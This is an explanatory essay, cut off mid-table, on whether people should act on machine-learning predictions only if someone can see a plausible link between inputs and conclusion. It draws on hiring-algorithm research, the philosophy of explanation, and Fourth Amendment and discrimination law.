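# Explainability as a condition for accepting a machine's inference

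## What it means to see a link between input and conclusion

A machine inference is a conclusion about a particular case that a computer model draws from data, such as that a patient has a disease, that a borrower will default, or that a parcel should be searched. A learning program builds the model, without anyone writing its rules by hand, by finding statistical relationships between the recorded facts of past cases and their known outcomes. The model then applies those relationships to a new case to reach a conclusion.

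Some lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists hold that people should act on a machine's conclusion only if somebody can see a believable connection between the input facts and that conclusion. This is the plausible-link requirement. Its critics answer that tested reliability, meaning a measured record of correct outputs on similar cases, is enough, or that people should scrutinize how developers built the system instead. Much of the disagreement depends on what "seeing a connection" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

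### The browser finding

A result from personnel research shows the difficulty. Cornerstone OnDemand, which sells recruiting software, looked at about 50,000 people who had taken its 45-minute online job assessment and then gone to work in customer service or sales. According to Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015), those who took the test in Firefox or Chrome, which most users had to install themselves, performed better and stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer, which came with the computer. Call centres lose an estimated 45 percent of their staff each year, so employers have good reason to want to predict who will stay.

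Suppose an employer built the finding into a hiring model. (Cornerstone's clients did not, because it would seem too intrusive, according to its chief analytics officer, Michael Housman.) A developer would first have to define a good employee by something a computer can measure, in this case months in the job. The training data would have a row for each past employee, with columns for browser and months in the job. If users of the default browsers had stayed, say, twenty months on average, the model would predict twenty months for a new applicant on Safari and twenty-three for one on Firefox. These are group averages, and many Safari users will stay longer than many Firefox users.

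The legal scholar Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, took up the finding because the rule is easy to state but hard to explain. She points out that data mining searches large data sets for whatever correlations they contain, rather than starting from a theory to test, and generally does so without regard to the reasons for those correlations.

### The link in the model and the link in the world

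The question "how does the browser lead to the prediction?" could be about either of two links. One is how the model computes its output from its inputs, which here is a single comparison that anyone can follow. The other is whatever makes browser choice and long service go together in the world, which nobody knows much about.

Kim considers three explanations for the correlation. Using a non-default browser might make an employee more dedicated, which she thinks unlikely. Some unobserved attribute might lead a person both to install a browser and to stay in a job, which she thinks likelier. Or the correlation might be a coincidence. If the browser were the cause, an employer could lengthen tenure by installing Firefox on every machine. If an unobserved attribute caused both, installing Firefox would not affect tenure, but browser choice would keep predicting it for as long as that choice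 reflected the attribute. If the correlation were a coincidence, it should disappear in the next 50,000 hires.

The published figures narrow the possible explanations only a little. They were roughly the same for Mac and PC users, so the browser is probably not just a proxy for the type of computer. But the data cover only people whom some firm had already hired, and they record the browser each person used to take a test, which someone else may have installed if, for example, the applicant borrowed a laptop.

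Housman said that the company's research had identified nothing to suggest causality, but he still offered a theory that installing Firefox shows you are "an informed consumer" who makes active choices. The management scholar Adam Grant gave a slightly different explanation in MPR News' *How do you spot a nonconformist?* (2016), saying that a person who wonders whether there is a better browser may be the kind of person who rejects other defaults in life too. Both explanations are believable, but neither man cited a test of his. If the data had shown Firefox users quitting sooner, somebody would surely have said that people who look for a better browser also look for a better job.

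### Inscrutable, nonintuitive, uncertain

The browser rule is puzzling even though nothing about it is hidden. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that calls for explanation have conflated two properties that need different remedies. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that a person cannot follow them from input to output. A relationship is nonintuitive when a person can state it clearly but cannot find a sensible explanation for it. They use "nonintuitive" to mean that intuition offers no help in understanding the relationship, whereas "counterintuitive" would suggest a result opposite to what one expected, and "unintuitive" a surprise that makes sense once explained.

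To test for inscrutability, they borrow the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's idea of simulatability, which is whether a person can run the model in their head. A person might do this completely, working out the right output for any set of inputs, or partly, knowing how the output changes when a few inputs change. Four mathematical properties affect how hard this is. In a linear model, each additional unit of an input changes the output by the same amount. In a monotonic model, the direction of an input's effect never reverses, so if a longer commute lowers the prediction at five miles, it also lowers it at fifty. In a continuous model, small changes in input never produce sudden jumps in output. The fourth property is dimensionality, the number of variables, and as it grows, a model quickly becomes too hard for most people to simulate. Kim describes a hiring service, Gild, whose algorithm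 computed around 300 variables about each person from thousands of smaller pieces of information, which is more than anyone could work through in their head.

The browser rule passes the simulatability test but is still nonintuitive. Kim also reports that the distance between home and workplace strongly predicts how long employees stay. This finding is just as simple, but it is easy to see why a long commute might wear a worker down. (The company that found it left it out of its hiring algorithm because where people live correlates with race.) So a reader who asks for "an explanation" of a model may want to understand its rules or to know why they hold, and answering one of these requests does not answer the other.

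A story that links input to conclusion still needs evidence. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. Her simplest example, which involves no machine learning, is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a board and moved any counter if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. Sullivan calls this a how-possibly explanation, because it showed how mild preferences could produce segregation. Whether such preferences actually segregate real cities remained an open question until researchers investigated years later and found some limited support.

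She then compares three neural networks, models built from many layers of simple computing units, that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, and does so more accurately than its competitors. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that routine screening had made the frequency of tests uninformative, and Sullivan infers that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. Such an input is a proxy: it stands in for something else.
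- The last sorts photographs from dating sites by the sexual orientation their owners had stated. With five pictures of each person, it picked the gay person out of a pair 91 percent of the time for men and 83 percent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the model also tracked grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones, and Sullivan judges the link uncertainty to be vast.

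Sullivan argues that opacity cannot be what limits our understanding of the phenomenon, since it is the same in all three. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, writes that others commonly echo the view that link uncertainty is a serious obstacle to scientific understanding. Sullivan's subject is what scientists can learn from a model, and extending her argument to what an official may do with one takes a further argument. Still, her distinction captures something about the browser that the word "nonintuitive" misses, which is that Housman's story stopped the correlation from seeming strange but left the link uncertainty unchanged.

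### Four demands

With these distinctions, we can state what someone might require before acting on a machine's inference. The requirements range from strict to lenient.

Seeing the link can mean knowing the mechanism, so that a person can say, with evidence, what produces the relationship. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe one exacting version from the philosophy of science, in which an explanation identifies, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly bring a phenomenon about. In the browser example, researchers would have to name the trait, measure it, and show how it leads people both to install software and to stay in a job, which nobody has done. Even if they succeeded, the result might still not feel natural. Selbst and Barocas point out that causes established by careful experiment can be as elaborate and unexpected as any correlation.

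One way to see the link is to **suspect a mechanism**. A person must be able to name something that could believably connect the inputs with the conclusion, but doesn't have to prove it, so a how-possibly explanation is enough. Housman's informed consumer meets this standard.

Seeing a link can mean **knowing which inputs mattered**. The employer must be able to say that the applicant scored well because of the browser, but need not know why browsers matter. The one-variable rule meets this demand in full, while a model with 300 variables may not.

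One possible demand is only for a good **track record**, meaning that the model has been right often enough on similar cases. Kim accepts this for credit card fraud, where she does not mind whether her bank understands what triggered an alert. The cardholder will discover a mistake and report it, and the model can improve. But an employer who wrongly turns an applicant away never sees that person work, so the mistake never enters the record. The Contraband Detector, an imaginary device in the legal literature that directs police searches without giving a reason, would satisfy this demand and no other.

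To meet the plausible-link requirement, an explanation must include a suspected mechanism connecting the input to the conclusion, and the two sides disagree over whether this is a good standard. It requires more than a list of inputs but much less than proof. This makes it attractive, because many useful predictions have no established mechanism, but also open to criticism, because a fluent person can meet it in a minute.

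Even an untested suspicion about why a rule works can suggest where it will fail. Some computers come with Chrome preinstalled. If Housman is right, someone who uses Chrome only because it came with her computer has shown nothing about herself, and the employer should stop counting it in her favour. An employer who had only the rule's track record would have no reason to expect trouble until the predictions began to go wrong.

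### Who has to see it

Whether a link is plausible depends on who is judging it. Erasmus and colleagues note that the philosopher Carlos Zednik has set out the kinds of knowledge that different stakeholders ought to require. Erasmus and colleagues themselves separate explaining from understanding. On their account, an explanation is still an explanation when complexity is added, although the added complexity can easily make it too hard for a given reader to understand. If they are right, the plausible-link requirement is largely a demand about understanding, so one has to ask who must understand the link.

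The official who decides, here a hiring manager, has the applicant in front of her and can notice that the general explanation does not fit him, for instance because he took the test at a public library. To do this, she needs a reason specific enough to compare with the facts of the case. An expert has background knowledge and can reject a relationship that an outsider would accept, as doctors did when a model for pneumonia patients treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. A link that means nothing to a manager may also be obvious to an expert. The requirement allows far more inferences if an expert's understanding is sufficient than if every official must also understand the link.

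The applicant, by contrast, wants to know whether he can dispute the conclusion or do something about it, so he needs the link explained in words he can use without training. But telling him could make the prediction less reliable. Grant remarked that many people who hear about the study conclude that they should download a new browser. If some underlying trait explains the finding, the download would raise the applicant's score without changing his chances of staying in the job. If enough applicants did this, their choice of browser would no longer predict anything.

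### A plausible explanation need not be faithful

The workings of the models discussed so far are visible, so the only doubt has been whether the links they use between input and conclusion hold in the world. An inscrutable model raises a further doubt, because someone has to produce an account of what it did, and that account may be convincing but wrong. The account is often a post hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model has given its output.

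An explanation is plausible if, were it true, it would account for the facts well and better than its rivals would. It is faithful if it reports what the model actually computed, whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. A hiring model with several hundred inputs might give an applicant a high score, and the manager might read that she chose her own browser, which suggests initiative. All of this may be true of her, and initiative may really keep people in their jobs, but if the model gave her the score because of her postcode, the explanation is plausible and unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. "The model added three months because she used Firefox" would faithfully report the simple rule described earlier, but it would not help most people understand the prediction.

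Selbst and Barocas recount a well-known case in which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues examined an image model that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, and found that it relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. That is a claim about the link in the model. The usual explanation, that photographers are more likely to find wolves where there is snow, is a claim about the link in the world, and Selbst and Barocas remark that it may not be true. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to check the original paper. They concluded that the story would have been just as compelling if it had been the huskies.

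Their lapse of memory is an anecdote about two people, but it shows why feeling convinced by an explanation is a poor way to judge how a model reached its conclusion. The manager who finds the remark about initiative persuasive still does not know whether the model used the browser at all. To find out, somebody has to change Firefox to Safari in the applicant's record, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the score changes.

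## The case for requiring an explanation before the state acts on a prediction

Police who act on a score they cannot explain may search the home of someone who has done nothing wrong. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a judge may issue a search warrant only if the police show "probable cause". The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez (2017) argues in *Plausible Cause* that the police must explain why the facts they observed point to a crime, and that a judge must be able to examine the explanation, even if a machine could find the guilty more reliably without giving one. In his view, probable cause has never been mainly about probability, despite its name.

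### An address and no reason

His main example is the Contraband Detector, an imaginary tool that finds homes likely to contain illegal weapons. At first it was right 30 percent of the time. Machine learning has raised the figure to about 80 percent, and the data scientists who audited the tool expect further improvement. It uses more than a hundred input variables, and the officers who rely on it don't know which of them mattered in a given case. They see only an address, such as "285 Court St., Apt. 2L". When they apply for a warrant and the judge asks about probable cause, they can tell her only how often the tool is right.

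The 80 percent is the tool's precision, meaning that about eighty of every hundred homes it picks out contain a weapon. It does not measure how many armed households the tool misses. Something 80 percent likely seems to count as probable, yet Brennan-Marquez thinks most people would feel uneasy if the judge signed. If the tool's record is a good enough reason for her to sign, it is also hard to see why a judge is needed, since a machine could issue a warrant automatically for every address the tool finds.

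Most commentators who wanted tighter control of such tools had argued that algorithms make mistakes. He thinks this is a poor argument because it gets weaker every time the algorithms improve, and if accuracy is all that matters, people may soon need machines to supervise them. So he assumes for the sake of argument that the tool is accurate and looks for an objection that still applies. He even accepts that requiring explanations may make policing less precise.

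He would let the police cite a prediction tool's output among the facts that support their theory of the crime, provided that people can understand the tool. This excludes black boxes and tools whose workings are public but too complex for a person to trace.

### Probable and plausible

A conclusion is probable if it is likely given the known facts. People can estimate this from past frequencies without understanding why those frequencies hold. Judging whether a conclusion is plausible requires comparing it with rival explanations of the same facts. A better explanation is simpler, covers more of the facts and fits better with what the observer already believes. The two judgments usually agree, but Brennan-Marquez gives examples in which they differ.

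Evan, a healthy eighteen-year-old, starts to have heart palpitations. He reads online about Marfan's syndrome, a rare tissue disorder that is also associated with long, thin limbs, and he is much lankier than either of his parents. The diagnosis is plausible because it would explain both the palpitations and his build, so he has good reason to call a doctor. But it is also improbable. Only two or three people in 10,000 have the classic form, so if Evan had to bet on the diagnosis, he should bet against it.

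However, Evan loses very little by making a phone call if he is wrong, whereas a search does serious harm to an innocent household. An explanation worth considering may still be a poor reason to search a home. Brennan-Marquez leaves open whether probable cause also requires some minimum likelihood. If it doesn't, a coherent story about an innocent person could be enough for a warrant.

His other example concerns electricity. Suppose that, in the past, 80 percent of homes using ten times the average amount were being used to manufacture drugs, and that manufacturers cannot avoid using that much. The link is easy to see, but the occupant might instead be a chef who practises at home, run a computer server, or have left the television on while travelling. He argues that nobody can tell from the meter reading alone how the criminal explanation compares with the innocent ones for this particular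 house, so the conclusion is probable but not comparatively plausible.

For the houses as a group, the 80 percent figure already takes innocent explanations into account, since chefs, servers and televisions together make up only the other 20 percent. But the judge has nothing to help her tell which kind of house this is, and one more fact, such as a catering van in the drive, might change her mind. Brennan-Marquez borrows the legal scholar Luke Meier's term "confidence" for whether there is enough information to judge a likelihood at all, as distinct from how high the likelihood is. In these terms, the police in the electricity case have a good lead but have stopped investigating too soon.

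He concludes that nobody can compare explanations unless the factual inputs are known, traceable and rich enough to generate more than one explanation. With the Contraband Detector, the officers do not know which facts produced the address and could not trace how they combined. With the electricity data, they know the single fact and can follow the reasoning, but one fact is not enough to generate more than one explanation.

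This makes his standard stricter than the plausible-link requirement. Electricity use meets that requirement easily, because drug manufacturing would explain the usage. He still refuses the search, since the police must also give the judge enough information to weigh their explanation against an innocent one.

### How he reads the Supreme Court

Brennan-Marquez claims that the Supreme Court already reasons this way. The Court has repeatedly declined to put a number on probable cause or on reasonable suspicion, the lower standard that allows police to briefly stop and frisk someone. It tells judges to look at all the circumstances together.

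In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), officers with a warrant to search a tavern for heroin patted down every customer, about a dozen people, and found heroin in Ventura Ybarra's cigarette packet. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller reported that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was carrying a gun at a bus stop. Police found three people there, frisked J.L., who was wearing plaid, and found a gun. The Supreme Court ruled both searches unlawful, although both had turned up what the police were looking for. The officers knew nothing about Ybarra except that he was in the tavern, and they had only the call to connect J.L. with a gun.

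Perhaps the Court doubted the accuracy of these methods, since many people in a bar are only drinking and anonymous callers sometimes lie. Brennan-Marquez thinks the results would have been the same even if the police had produced a study showing that 51 percent of the tavern's weekday-afternoon customers had some connection to drugs, or that 60 percent of local anonymous tips were true. Such figures would have made guilt more probable but given no reason to reject the obvious innocent explanation in the particular case. He may be right, but his reading depends on guessing how the justices would have treated evidence they never saw.

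*Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) comes closer to a test, because the defendant argued from a probability. Police found crack cocaine and about $700 in a car carrying three men, and arrested all three when none would say whose drugs they were. Joseph Pringle argued that there was only a one-in-three chance that the drugs belonged to any one of them. The Court never decided whether that was enough. The justices thought it reasonable to infer that the men were in business together, because a drug dealer would be unlikely to bring along an innocent person who could testify against him. This supports Brennan-Marquez, since they responded to a probability with an explanation. Someone who prefers to rely on probabilities could reply that the explanation mattered because it raised the chance for each man well above a third.

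Brennan-Marquez examines *United States v. Sokolow* (1989) most closely. Andrew Sokolow had flown from Honolulu to Miami and back, more than twenty hours in the air, for a stay of about 48 hours. He had paid $2,100 from a roll of twenty-dollar bills, checked no luggage and seemed nervous, and his telephone number was listed under a different name. Drug agents stopped him at the airport and later found cocaine. The Court agreed that each fact was consistent with innocent travel, but upheld the stop because of their combination. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, explained the facts away one at a time. Brennan-Marquez thinks this missed the majority's point that no innocent story covered all of them together. He adds that there might have been such a story if it had been Super Bowl weekend in Miami.

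### Radar guns and drug dogs

Police stop drivers every day because of a radar gun reading, though few officers could explain how the gun works. Brennan-Marquez accepts that a theory of suspicion would be absurd if it ruled this out. Drug dogs are a harder case for him, because a dog can't tell anyone what it smelled.

He answers by changing what the officer has to explain. When a radar gun shows a high speed or a dog signals that it has found drugs, the explanation is either that the person has broken the law or that the instrument has failed. An officer on the spot can usually tell which is more plausible. He therefore insists that a radar reading alone never justifies a stop, even though the surrounding facts will nearly always support it.

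In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered when police may search based on a drug-sniffing dog's alert. Florida's highest court had required the state to produce a full set of records on the dog's reliability. The justices rejected that requirement and asked instead whether all the facts surrounding the alert would make a reasonably prudent person expect to find contraband. Many scholars fear that the decision lets police search whenever a dog alerts. Brennan-Marquez replies that lower courts look first at the dog's performance under controlled conditions and then at the circumstances of the particular alert. For instance, a federal court in Arkansas declined to rely on a well-trained dog's alert, mostly because of the sweltering heat and the unfamiliar situation.

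A dog that does well in controlled tests can still be wrong about most of the cars it alerts to. Suppose it alerts to 90 percent of cars that contain drugs and 10 percent of cars that don't. If 20 cars in every 1,000 contain drugs, it will alert to 18 of those and 98 of the others, so fewer than one alert in six will be correct. Richard Myers, whom Brennan-Marquez cites, used this kind of calculation to argue that inferring guilt from an alert is often statistically unsound. The Contraband Detector's 80 percent is the share of its alerts that are correct, which is far higher than many dogs could achieve.

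The dog cases therefore fit his theory less comfortably than he suggests. A court that accepts an alert does not learn how the dog reached it. The judge relies on the dog's tested reliability and then looks for signs that this alert was an exception, and it is unclear why she could not do the same with a machine. He answers that the Detector's output comes without context. An officer who sees that a dog is hot and confused has some reason to doubt its alert, but an address on a screen gives him no such grounds for doubt. A dog that alerts beside a suitcase also shows the police where to search, while a tool that picks out a traveller does not show whether they should search his bag or his house. These differences are real, but they arise because the imaginary tool displays so little, and its developers could presumably make it display more.

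### What explanations are meant to protect

Most of Brennan-Marquez's argument concerns values other than accuracy. If the Detector relies heavily on race, or on a proxy such as a postcode, he argues that judges should scrutinize its inferences more closely even if they predict crime well, because the Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws. Courts have let police use race when a witness described a suspect, but one federal appeals court made clear that a general profile of criminality based on race would be unacceptable. A judge who sees only an address cannot tell which kind of inference she is approving.

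Freedom of association raises a similar problem. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), prosecutors told the jury at a sentencing hearing that the defendant belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, a white-supremacist prison gang. The majority ruled against the prosecutors because they had shown only that he held abstract beliefs. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that membership obviously revealed something about the man's character. Brennan-Marquez takes the decision to mean that officials may not rely on some inferences, however well they predict, until they have tried to separate protected activity from unprotected activity.

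The legal scholar Andrew Selbst pointed out in a response published the same year, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), that testing can address both concerns. An auditor can change the race or group membership in a record, just as one could change an applicant's browser, and see how the output changes. The auditor also has to allow for other inputs that vary with race. This would tell a judge what she needs to know about discrimination, though not everything about how the tool works.

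Brennan-Marquez also appeals to fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what conduct the law forbids. In his example, police looking for an illegal gambling ring search the apartment of a woman named Lyra and find nothing. In one version, a supervisor tells her that neighbours had reported a stream of visitors and that her apartment, near the back door, would suit a gambling parlour. The visitors had come to parties her younger brother gave while she was on holiday. In the other version, the supervisor can tell her only that a detector picked out her home and that the detector is usually right.

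He argues that the second answer leaves the public with no idea what prompts a search. But he admits that Lyra could hardly have foreseen the first one either. Selbst objects that the legal doctrine concerns notice of which acts are crimes, and that teaching people which innocent acts look criminal would discourage those acts. The objection seems right, and it makes fair notice the weakest of these arguments.

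The example better illustrates what Brennan-Marquez calls the other side of the story. Lyra can answer the first supervisor because she knows about her brother, but she has nothing to say to the second. Warrant hearings take place without the suspect, so Brennan-Marquez wants the judge to imagine the best innocent account on the suspect's behalf and compare it with the police's theory. A judge given only an address cannot do this. The judge's imagination is a modest safeguard, but it is the only one the suspect has at that stage.

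He also worries about police discretion. If the Detector produced a thousand addresses, each 80 percent likely to contain a weapon, officers could choose among them as they liked, knowing that a judge would approve any of them. Which illegal gun owners the tool finds would also depend on its training data. A tool trained on street crime would find a different sort of owner than one trained on cases of people who refuse on principle to register their guns. Explaining each search is only one possible remedy for these problems. A court could order the police to proceed in random order, and an inspector could examine the training data.

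Brennan-Marquez argues that even if developers can test for some of these values and courts can write rules for others, someone still has to review individual cases, because nobody can be sure in advance which values a case will raise or how much weight each should have when they conflict. He calls the ability to settle such conflicts prudence, a term he takes from the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel, and doubts that anyone could write it down as a formula for a machine to apply. He concedes that most decisions about suspicion raise none of these problems and that a machine could in theory make them, but someone has to notice the exceptions.

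### The puzzle of statistical evidence

Long before machine learning, legal scholars argued about whether a bare statistic could prove a case. In the best-known example, a bus causes an accident, and the only evidence that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company is that the company owns 70 percent of the buses in town. A civil plaintiff must prove her case by a "preponderance of the evidence", which many people take to mean a probability above 50 percent. Yet most people think the plaintiff in this case should lose. They would let her win if an eyewitness who was right only 70 percent of the time had identified a Blue Bus. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case, from 1977, raises the same problem.

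David Enoch and Talia Fisher, on whose work Brennan-Marquez draws, explain the difference in terms of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, Blue Bus would still own 70 percent of the buses, but the eyewitness would probably have named a different company.

The test gives no clear answer for the Contraband Detector. If the tool relies on ammunition purchases, its output might well have been different had there been no gun in the apartment, but if it relies on the neighbourhood and the tenants' ages, it would have picked out the same address either way. The tool could be 80 percent accurate in both cases, so people who cannot see its inputs do not know whether its output is more like an eyewitness's testimony or the share of buses.

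Michael Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, denies that there is a puzzle. He and Ronald Allen have long defended relative plausibility, the view that legal proof consists of comparing the parties' explanations, and Brennan-Marquez built on their work. Pardo argues that the puzzle arises only if 70 percent measures the strength of the evidence and the legal standard is a number that this strength must exceed, and he rejects both assumptions. He thinks the Blue Bus story leaves out too much for anyone to decide the case, an objection similar to the complaint about the electricity bill.

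Pardo adds that American law does not treat statistical evidence as a separate category. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs to use a group average to establish liability to each of them. Enoch and Levi Spectre replied in 2019 that their theory covered only cases like Blue Bus, and Pardo answers that he cannot see how the *Tyson* evidence differs. His point counts against anyone who would reject the Detector merely because its evidence is statistical, but it does not address the Detector's lack of an explanation.

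Pardo also prefers a different test, safety, which measures how easily the evidence could have led to a false conclusion. By this test, an identification by a witness who would have picked any photograph he was shown is poor evidence even if he is right. If only an elaborate disguise could have fooled the witness, his identification is good evidence, because such a disguise is unlikely. Investigators can apply this test to a machine if they can find out which changes in a case would have altered its output.

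An attempt to end the quarrel between plausibility and probability came from Stanley Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*. He argues that they describe the same task at different levels, much as "sorting a list" describes what a program does and a particular sorting procedure describes how. He relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which states that if degrees of plausibility are numbers and satisfy some basic rules of consistency, they must behave like probabilities. Relative plausibility is then the ratio of two probabilities, known as the posterior odds:

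P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Here H₁ and H₂ are the rival explanations and E is the evidence. The first ratio on the right shows how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than the other does, and the second compares how likely they were beforehand.

If this is correct, the examples that separate plausibility from probability look different. For Evan, three cases in 10,000 give starting odds of about 1 to 3,300. Even if his symptoms were a hundred times more likely with Marfan's than without it, the odds would rise only to about 1 to 33. Marfan's could still be more probable than a particular alternative, such as another rare disease, but he would be far more likely not to have it. In the electricity case, 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of drug manufacturing over all the innocent explanations combined, so a judge who accepted Lazic's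 equation would have her comparison.

Lazic suggests giving incomplete evidence less weight by raising the first ratio on the right to a power between 0 and 1. If both explanations started out equally likely, a power of one half would reduce odds of 4:1 to 2:1. But no power above zero can turn a ratio that favours guilt into one that doesn't. The equation cannot express what Brennan-Marquez wants the judge to say about the electricity bill, which is that she cannot yet compare the explanations. Brennan-Marquez would have to reject the opening assumption that every state of the evidence yields a number, and he has not clearly done so. In a footnote he warmly recommends Edward Cheng's model, which compares explanations by dividing one probability by the other.

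### "All evidence is statistical"

Some Fourth Amendment scholars think that suspicion about a particular person is never different in kind from a statistic. Brennan-Marquez quotes Christopher Slobogin, who calls the distinction between individual and general suspicion meaningless, and Jane Bambauer, who argues that a finer generalization is still a generalization. For example, an officer who sees a car weaving and decides that the driver is drunk is relying on the general observation that drunk drivers often weave. On this view, courts should ask how often a method of investigation finds wrongdoing and how many innocent people it disturbs.

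Brennan-Marquez accepts that every piece of evidence may be statistical. He replies that the pieces can still form an explanation of the case or fail to, and that the relationship between them makes suspicion particular. Sokolow's cash, short stay and apparent alias each prove little, but drug trafficking would explain them together.

Selbst thinks this describes the same process in different words. As he reads *Sokolow*, the Court listed six facts (he includes Miami's reputation as a source of drugs) and decided that together they made a crime more likely. It didn't ask the agents why those facts suggested a crime. The order of the facts didn't matter either, though it would in a story. If the trip had fallen on Super Bowl weekend, that would have been a seventh fact, one that made a crime less likely, and a model with that input would have lowered its estimate. An officer who sees someone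 leave a known drug house with a package likewise draws on what happened in similar cases, and a causal story helps her make sense of it.

He is right that a model can account for innocent explanations if its data include facts that distinguish them. But his reply gives weaker support to the claim that a court may do without the explanation. In *Sokolow*, everyone could see the six facts, so Marshall could dispute each of them in his dissent, which he could not have done if he had been given only a score.

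### A more realistic machine

Selbst mainly objects that the Contraband Detector could not exist. A real model's output depends on its inputs. If one input is whether an address is a house or an apartment, the probability will change when the police supply that fact, but in the example it stays at 80 percent whatever anyone learns. He concludes that the argument is about a magical device. This is partly unfair, because a tool can be right about 80 percent of the homes it picks out while giving each a different score. But Brennan-Marquez sometimes treats the 80 percent average as the probability for every address, and he never describes the inputs.

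A real judge would not have to decide on the accuracy rate alone, either. Even if nobody could describe the whole model, someone could ask the engineers what they assumed and where the training data came from, or vary the inputs and watch the output. Selbst therefore argues that a demand for "an explanation" is incomplete until it specifies which question the explanation should answer. His example is the anonymous tip in *J.L.*, where the justices wanted signs that the informant was reliable but did not ask for a full account of how he had come to make the call. The equivalent for a machine would be validity testing and openness to audit. But the opinion, as Brennan-Marquez quotes it, mentions the informant's "basis of knowledge" as well as his truthfulness, so the Court cared to some extent about how he knew.

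Selbst imagines a "Kontraband Detektor" to isolate what human judgment adds. The machine shows the court its six inputs along with the probability. If the inputs were the facts of *Sokolow*, the justices would approve the stop and could ignore the machine, but they might refuse if it reported the same probability from six unfamiliar facts. The machine is equally reliable in both cases, so the only difference is whether the facts match the justices' intuitions. If the plausible-link requirement tests only for that match, it favours what judges already find familiar.

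The familiar reasons people give for acting also have a poor record, and they need checking against outcomes just as a machine's predictions do. In the 2013 case over New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, the court found that only 6 percent of stops led to an arrest, and that on 36 percent of the forms the officer had not identified a suspected crime. One of the reasons officers ticked most often was "Furtive Movements", a judgement the judge thought unconscious racial bias could affect. The officers had given reasons, but only a count of the results showed how little many of them were worth. Brennan-Marquez himself treats the low success rate as evidence that many stops had no intelligible basis.

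Even so, Selbst would keep the judge. A model uses only the facts in its data, and a person may notice that something is missing or that the result makes no sense. He disagrees with Brennan-Marquez about tracing the whole path from inputs to output, which he considers unnecessary and often impossible. But the judge would still need to know what the inputs were. Suppose she remembers that Sokolow's trip fell on Super Bowl weekend. If the model did not include the game, she should doubt the score more. If it did, the score is already lower because of the game, and doubting it further would count the same fact twice.

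## The case for rejecting predictors that nobody can account for

Most of what Brennan-Marquez says about the state's power does not apply to an employer who turns down an applicant because of a computer's score, since she does not break into anyone's home. But she may still be relying on a pattern that ought not to count. The pattern may be a coincidence, or it may predict who will do well only because it reveals each applicant's race or sex. Several scholars have argued that the law should sometimes forbid people to use a predictor when nobody can say why it works.

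Testing a predictor on new employees protects better against coincidence than against discrimination. Suppose a developer looks at 2,000 facts about past employees, none of which has anything to do with their work, and keeps every fact that passes the usual test of statistical significance. A useless fact passes that test 5 percent of the time, so she will keep about 100. If she repeats the test on a different set of employees, about 95 of the 100 will fail. But if a firm's supervisors give women lower ratings than men for the same work, any fact that reveals an employee's sex will keep predicting the ratings, no matter how many new employees she tests it on.

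### Why a correlation is too easy a defence

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of one of these characteristics, and disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral excludes one group much more than another. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school diploma and a passing score on intelligence tests.

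In a disparate impact case, the plaintiffs must first show that an employment practice has an unequal effect on a group. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by pointing to another practice that would serve the employer as well and do less harm to the group.

Kim argues that this defence loses its meaning when the practice is a data-mined model. The developer built the model by searching for facts that correlate with good performance, so its scores correlate with good performance. If that correlation were enough to make a model job related, almost any model would pass.

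### A hiring model in Zootopia

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), a law professor and an epidemiologist, present their answer in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* as a court's opinion in an invented case. The police department of Zootopia, a state populated by animals, has a history of favouring carnivores over herbivores, and the court treats an animal's diet like a person's race. The department now hires by computer. Officer Clawhauser assembled the personnel files of past and present officers, with thousands of facts about each, from their time in the 100-metre dash to their favourite song by the pop singer Gazelle. He deleted their species, then used a machine-learning program to predict each officer's Bellwether Index, a measure of performance that combines cases closed, supervisors' ratings, civilian complaints and an examination.

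The department started by hiring applicants with a predicted index of 120 or more. For an applicant who otherwise resembles Clawhauser, preferring the song "Try Everything" adds 1.8 points. Before the model, the department hired herbivores roughly in proportion to their share of applicants, but it has hired almost none since.

Grimmelmann and Westreich remove the easier grounds for complaint. The court takes it as settled that the data are accurate and sufficient, that the civilians who filed complaints were not prejudiced against herbivores, and that the department did not choose the index or the threshold in order to exclude them. Four officers stand for the whole data set:

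| Officer | Diet | Actual index | Model's score |
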